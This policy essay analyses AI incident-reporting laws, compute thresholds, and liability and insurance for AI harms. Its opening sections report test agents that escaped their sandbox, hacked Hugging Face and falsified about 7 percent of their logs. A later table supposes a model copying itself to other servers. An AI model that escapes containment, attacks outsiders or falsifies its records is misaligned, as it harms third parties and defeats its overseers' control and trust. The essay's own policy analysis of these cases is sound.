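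*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, which leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena consider it arguable that the agents deceived OpenAI, but they find it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, which is that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack.

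Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The investigation published on 26 August found false entries in about 7 percent of the logs, which is fairly direct evidence of deception. The state had given its answer 16 days earlier. Its position is still defensible, because stolen passwords fall far short of 50 casualties. But SB 53's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks as one of three kinds of conduct, and the agents carried one out against a real company. A law about warning signs should make clear whether it covers such a case.

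The AI Act may not have covered the attack either. An unreleased model did most of the hacking, and the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test is still exempt once its agents are inside somebody else's network, a situation the drafters probably did not expect.

A report to California would have contained little anyway. The form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require details Arnold and Llerena would want, such as how hard the test environment was to escape or what earlier warnings the company had. The report would also be exempt from public records requests, so the public would see only an anonymised yearly summary, which the state starts producing in 2027.

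### Harm between the cut-offs

The three events show two gaps in the state laws. The laws exclude accidents and attacks that people direct, however large. They also leave out near misses, so the states may never hear of precursors like the ones nuclear regulators study.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes an earlier version of New York's bill with a wider reporting duty, which covered incidents that had only the potential for serious harm. Supporters of California's bill also narrowed it as it went through the legislature, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

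Another gap is harm that accumulates. If criminals used agents to commit 100,000 frauds of $20,000 each, victims would lose $2 billion, twice California's cut-off. But California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident and does not define the term, so a prosecutor might argue that the frauds were one incident, while the developer would argue that they were separate. The Dutch benefits scandal would not qualify, because it built up over years and involved no frontier model. Under the AI Act, however, the unlawful use of nationality by the model used in that case could be a serious incident.

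OpenAI's proposal would close part of the gap for near misses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California in August to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. But unless developers must also report what they find, one could detect a break-in and not disclose it.

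Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that don't need a quick response, and a simple notice followed by a fuller account where speed matters. This seems a good answer to the usual objection to a wider duty, which is that trivial reports would overwhelm an emergency office. A developer could, with little effort, send a quarterly list of every time an agent got out of its test environment, and the state could ask for details of the few that looked serious. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so there is a channel for such a list. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, since the law's purpose is to gather evidence for later policy.

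An event that falls outside the reporting rules may still break other laws. New York's duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's right to a remedy (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), so a victim can still sue for damages.

### One model with many uses

Classifying AI systems by use works well for a system that does one thing. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk from the day the company sells it, and it is clear whom it could hurt. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the same model may write birthday poems and rank job applicants without any change to its weights.

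The AI Act deals with this through the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. If a company offers a chatbot for general office work and a hospital sets it up to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It takes on duties such as managing the system's risks and documenting how it works. This reasonably puts responsibility on whoever chose the dangerous use. But the hospital did not train the model, so it has to rely on its own tests and whatever the developer tells it.

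Many risky uses also begin without anyone deciding on them. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot a medical question changes its use for that one question, and no compliance officer will find out. An agent that breaks out of a test isn't being put to any listed use.

### Why laws count computing

The drafters added a category based on computing because large models can be dangerous in ways that no list of uses predicts. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe computing as the common first filter for deciding which models need closer oversight. A developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight and every token of training text. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

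6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. The EU would require its developer to assess systemic risks, but California would not require it to report incidents, even though the model is equally dangerous in both places.

The amount of computing used to train a model serves as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which nobody can identify by inspecting the model's weights. Lawmakers could base the threshold on the abilities themselves, as OpenAI does, but tests for them come after at least some of the training, and a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. It can determine this from the amount of computing it plans to use. That amount is loosely connected with danger, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm if they are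 misused or get out of control.

The connection weakens over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

It would then have the same abilities but fall far below California's line. The amount of computing also doesn't measure which tools a company attaches to a model or how long it lets an agent run, and both affected what happened in July. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a smaller model as dangerous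 on its own authority. The EU's approach is better suited to a computing threshold, which is expected to go out of date.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some researchers object to building rules around catastrophes. Raman and colleagues warn that thresholds for the misuse of advanced, "at times futuristic" capabilities can draw attention away from existing hazards. They want large-scale discrimination and misinformation to count as intolerable risks too. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can comply fully without checking whether its model discriminates.

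A related claim is that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about harms it causes today, such as biased decisions, or about its benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

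The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more overall. With so many participants, a large distraction effect would have been hard to miss, so this is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

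The experiments did not measure what governments do, and government budgets are fixed in the short run. If an agency moves 10 of its 40 inspectors to frontier models, only 30 remain for benefit systems and hiring software, no matter how much the inspectors worry about both. A legislature also has a limited number of days in session. To detect this displacement, researchers would have to compare staff, spending and bills before and after governments took up catastrophic risk.

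The EU's recent changes are weak evidence that worry about catastrophes displaces attention to present harms. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses, which mostly concern present harms, and left the rules for the largest models in force. But the European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which could have happened without anyone worrying about catastrophes.

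## Liability and insurance for small and very large losses

Laws such as California's SB 53 require AI developers to document risks and report incidents, but they do not compensate victims. To get compensation, a victim usually has to sue, and the defendant's insurer often pays. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not focus on liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

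Liability is meant to compensate victims and prevent harm. A company that expects to pay $10 million for an accident has reason to spend up to $10 million to avoid it. Liability can serve both purposes only if someone is able to pay the damages.

### Why small losses are easy to insure

Suppose a business that uses a chatbot has a 1 percent chance each year of facing a $50,000 claim, perhaps from a customer who acted on bad advice. The expected loss is $500 a year, but in any given year the business loses either nothing or $50,000.

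An insurer that charges 100 such businesses $650 each collects $65,000, enough for one claim. In about one year in four it will face two or more. If it has 10,000 customers instead, it collects $6.5 million, and claims will exceed that less than once in 500 years. (Both figures leave out the insurer's running costs.) For a single business, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $4,975. For the average over n independent businesses, it is:

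$4,975 ÷ √n

| Policies | Expected loss per policy | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $4,975 |
| 100 | $500 | $498 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $50 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $5 |

The insurer can therefore charge only a little more than the expected loss, and each business exchanges a small chance of a damaging bill for a cost it can plan for. This works because the insurer can estimate the 1 percent from past claims, the claims arrive separately, and the insurer can afford to pay them all.

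### What fails as losses grow

Insurers run short of data first. Suppose each business instead has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $5 million, for example because an AI agent deletes its customers' records. The expected loss is still $500, but an insurer with 10,000 customers will see only about one claim a year. After ten years and ten claims, the fair price could be anywhere from about $240 to $920. If the agents have changed so much that only the latest year's data is relevant, and that year had one claim, the fair price could be anywhere from about $13 to $2,800.

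At a larger scale, the claims are no longer independent. If all 10,000 businesses in the first example use the same model and a faulty update makes every chatbot give the same bad advice, the insurer owes $500 million, or 77 years of premiums. This is a correlated failure, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. To be sure it could pay, the insurer would need almost $500 million in reserve. If investors wanted a 10 percent yearly return on that money, the return alone would cost nearly $5,000 per policy, about ten times the expected loss.

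Insurers can reduce this problem by selling to businesses that use different models, but only a few companies make the most capable ones. With four equally popular models, a fault in one would still produce $125 million in claims. An insurer may not even know which model a customer depends on, because the customer's accounting software may use another company's model. Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, or to buyers of catastrophe bonds, who earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This spreads the loss more widely but does not reduce it.

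The largest losses exceed what insurers can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability and property cover. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital for everything they cover, including hurricanes. A $200 billion AI disaster would use up almost a fifth of that capital.

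### Trout's four kinds of accident

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents, so his employer could gain if governments made such insurance compulsory. He states that the company did not fund the research. He sorts accidents by their size and frequency, and by whether they hurt a company's customers or outsiders:

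| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Somebody follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces another person's copyrighted work |
| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

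Seven months after Trout wrote this, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident similar to the last example, though the known costs were far below $100 million.

Market pressure works best on small, frequent harms to customers. A traveller who gets a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot can complain, post a bad review and book with a competitor next time. Developers have reason to reduce such errors even if nobody sues, because doing so gives them a better product to sell.

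Market pressure is weaker when the harm is a rare disaster that falls on outsiders. People who never bought the product cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. Because disasters are rare, customers cannot tell a developer that spends heavily on preventing them from one that spends nothing. The manager who approved the spending may have left long before it prevents anything. A disaster at one company also hurts its competitors, as Three Mile Island hurt other American nuclear operators, so each company bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

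Trout concludes that liability and insurance can add the most for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. He sees much less need for governments to intervene over small harms to customers, for which insurers are already developing products. This makes his view somewhat more credible, because firms like his employer sell new policies that mostly cover such harms.

### A company that can lose only what it owns

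Consider a developer with $20 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm.

1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million a year in expected harm

1/1,000 × $20 billion = $20 million a year in expected loss to the owners

The developer is judgment-proof for the other 90 percent. Suppose a safeguard that costs $50 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm, twice its cost, but save the owners only $10 million. Owners who considered only their own expected loss would not buy it.

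Now suppose the government makes the developer buy $20 billion of insurance, the most the market can supply. An accurate premium would be $20 million a year. The owners would also still face an expected loss of $20 million a year from their own funds. The safeguard would halve that loss, and if the insurer recognised it and halved the premium too, the owners would save $20 million in total. That is less than the $50 million the safeguard costs. For the safeguard to pay for itself, the developer would need $80 billion of cover, four times Trout's $20 billion ceiling.

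Trout once considered this the main problem with frontier developers' incentives, but he has changed his mind. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay a $20 billion judgment. When he collected his figures in 2025, he thought such a judgment might bankrupt OpenAI and would probably bankrupt several smaller developers. The leading start-ups have become much more valuable since then. This strengthens his point for a $20 billion loss, but not for a $200 billion one. He also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

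One reason for doubt is that owners also lose future profits when a company goes bankrupt. If those profits were worth $80 billion in the example, the owners would have $100 billion at stake, and the safeguard would just pay for itself. But a start-up that is losing money may be more afraid of falling behind its competitors than of an accident, and so spend less on safety. Trout thinks this competitive pressure is the stronger effect at present.

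Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. A court could award them after a smaller accident, while the company can still pay. In the example, the owners ignore $180 million of expected harm a year. If smaller accidents with the same cause happened once every two years, an extra $360 million in damages for each one would cover that amount. But to calculate that sum, a court would need to know the chance of the disaster.

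### Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover reactor accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has extended it until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
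|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies |
| Shared layer | About $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in total | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after an accident |
| Surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, $750 million in total | The same owners |
| Anything more | No set amount | Congress decides |

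The first three layers total about $16.3 billion. An owner pays the insurance pool about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. The owner pays nothing into the shared layer until an accident somewhere causes more than $500 million of damage, and then has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). At that rate, the shared layer would take more than six years to pay out in full, and some victims might have to wait.

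No U.S. nuclear accident has yet required payments from the shared layer of insurance. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available.

The usual objection is that the liability cap is a subsidy. Suppose there were a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident at one of the 95 reactors. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $83.7 billion. Their expected loss would be about $84 million a year, or $880,000 per reactor, which is nearly as much as the premium for a single-reactor site. Nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is because reactor owners do not pay this amount. The regulator itself says that the cap helped to attract private investment, which supports the objection.

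Without a cap, an owner with $10 billion would pay victims of a $100 billion accident only $10 billion before going bankrupt. The shared layer gives victims more because the owners of undamaged plants also contribute. The cap does the most harm if it stays in place after the industry can afford to cover more. Continuing to raise the amount that owners must cover would be a better reform than abolishing the cap.

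The nuclear industry's shared layer would be hard to copy for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Six companies paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear layer, each would have to promise $2.5 billion, and the smaller ones might be unable to pay it.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many businesses already have some insurance cover for AI that they didn't ask for. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes put her in hospital, the shop's general liability policy may pay because it doesn't exclude chatbots. Insurers once covered cyberattacks in the same unplanned way, which they called "silent cyber". They then excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them, and the law firm Fenwick sees insurers doing the same with AI.

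In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a general liability policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises them:

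| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer will not cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

The shop in the example would lose its cover under the first form. None of the forms would have affected Air Canada in the Moffatt case, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses like the passenger's. Companies insure against mistakes that cause such losses with errors and omissions policies. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for ones that protect company directors. It applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material was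 made by AI.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. CSIS warns that many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. That may be true of a small clinic, but approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and in July nobody could tell Insurance Journal how many policies contained one. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusion forms, argues that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover these businesses at all.

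Other insurers have developed policies specifically for AI, including AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and AiShelter, and the established companies Chubb and Munich Re. In late 2025, Trout found that these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for catastrophes, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. He expects no offers much above $500 million. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year, which is a fair price only if the insurer expects to pay the whole sum about once in 12 years. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent, so the high price mostly reflects how little insurers know.

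Frontier developers can already get general liability, cyber, and errors and omissions policies, and Trout reports that brokers expect these to cover most of the AI claims seen so far. But these policies almost always exclude nuclear or radiological harm, critical infrastructure failure, and acts resembling war. They also limit what the insurer pays for one underlying mistake, however many people sue over it. A developer could therefore be well insured against wrong answers but have almost no cover for the events its own safety framework addresses.

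The largest companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. This can save money, but the parent company still bears the loss, and no outsider has a financial reason to question its precautions.

### Proving fault and setting a price

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. After a crane collapses, engineers may find a cracked bolt and a missed inspection. If a coding agent wipes an architect's drawings, nobody can find a comparable defect inside the model. The architect would have to show, without having the developer's test records, that a careful developer would have run some further test and that the test would have revealed the problem.

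*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* identifies this burden of proof as a problem that private insurance cannot solve alone. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If victims can prove their case only one time in five, a $10 million harm costs the developer and its insurer $2 million on average, and the insurer has no reason to demand more care than a $2 million loss would justify. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies.

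Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Trout favours it for a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Victims would not have to argue over which tests the developer should have run, but they would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. That could be difficult in a cyberattack where criminals used several models.

Opacity also makes premiums unreliable. An insurer can't inspect a model as it would a boiler, so it has to rely on tests, claims from earlier versions, or loss models like those SaferAI built for cyberattacks. Competition can make the errors worse. Suppose a developer's true expected loss is $1 million a year, and five insurers estimate it at $0.4 million, $0.7 million, $1 million, $1.3 million and $1.6 million. If each charges what it estimates, the developer buys from the cheapest, which loses an average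 of $600,000 a year even though the average estimate is correct. Experienced insurers know about this "winner's curse" and add a margin when they are unsure, so an opaque system is expensive to insure even if it is safe.

Trout found that insurers had priced other rare disasters reasonably well when they had identified the danger, as with reactor accidents, but badly when they had not thought of it, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. He adds that markets and governments did not foresee these events either.

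### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents may inspect its customers, give discounts for precautions or refuse to cover the careless. But an insured customer also has less to lose from an accident, and so less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. People disagree about which effect is larger.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on the example of cyber insurance, which they think did little to improve security. According to Trout's summary, they found that insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches hidden. This can reduce what a company owes but make the next breach more likely, because others cannot learn what went wrong. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's claims are a poor guide to which precautions will work. Both problems could be worse with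 AI, which changes at least as fast as cyber threats.

Tech Policy Press takes a more favourable view of the same history, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is a real gain because a stolen password alone is no longer enough to get in. But multi-factor authentication is a simple precaution that an insurer can check with one question on a form, and nothing comparable exists yet for keeping an AI agent within its task.

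Trout accepts that insurers often fail to reduce harm, but argues that the results depend on the market. In cyber insurance, most policies are small, so careful inspection costs more than it saves. If an insurer pays for research into better security, its competitors' customers benefit too. The harm also comes from criminals, who may move on to a weaker target. He expects better results where one specialised insurer covers a few large companies against accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Car insurers fund the institute that compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, and the institute's crash tests have helped make cars safer.

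The nuclear example is weaker evidence than it seems that insurers improve safety. Operators already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island melted down, as Trout admits. The industry improved afterwards, when plant owners formed a mutual insurer, which they own, and a body that inspects plants. But they did so under a regulator that could take away their licences, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much the insurers achieved by themselves.

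Trout wants governments to require the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes for $2 billion or more, and to bar them from using captive insurers. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover these risks, so he wants the developers to form a mutual. If they don't, the government would make insurers form a pool that charges more. Courts judging negligence tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer for all developers might prefer to keep the industry's standards low. This is one of Trout's reasons for preferring strict liability.

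For the developer with $20 billion in assets, $2 billion of cover would cost only $2 million a year if priced accurately, too little to change any decision. At the 8 percent that insurers might charge, it would cost $160 million. A one-third discount for adopting the $50 million safeguard would then save $53 million, enough to pay for a measure that the owners had no financial reason to buy. Before offering the discount, the insurer would have to be satisfied that the safeguard works, and it would depend on the same incomplete tests as the developer.
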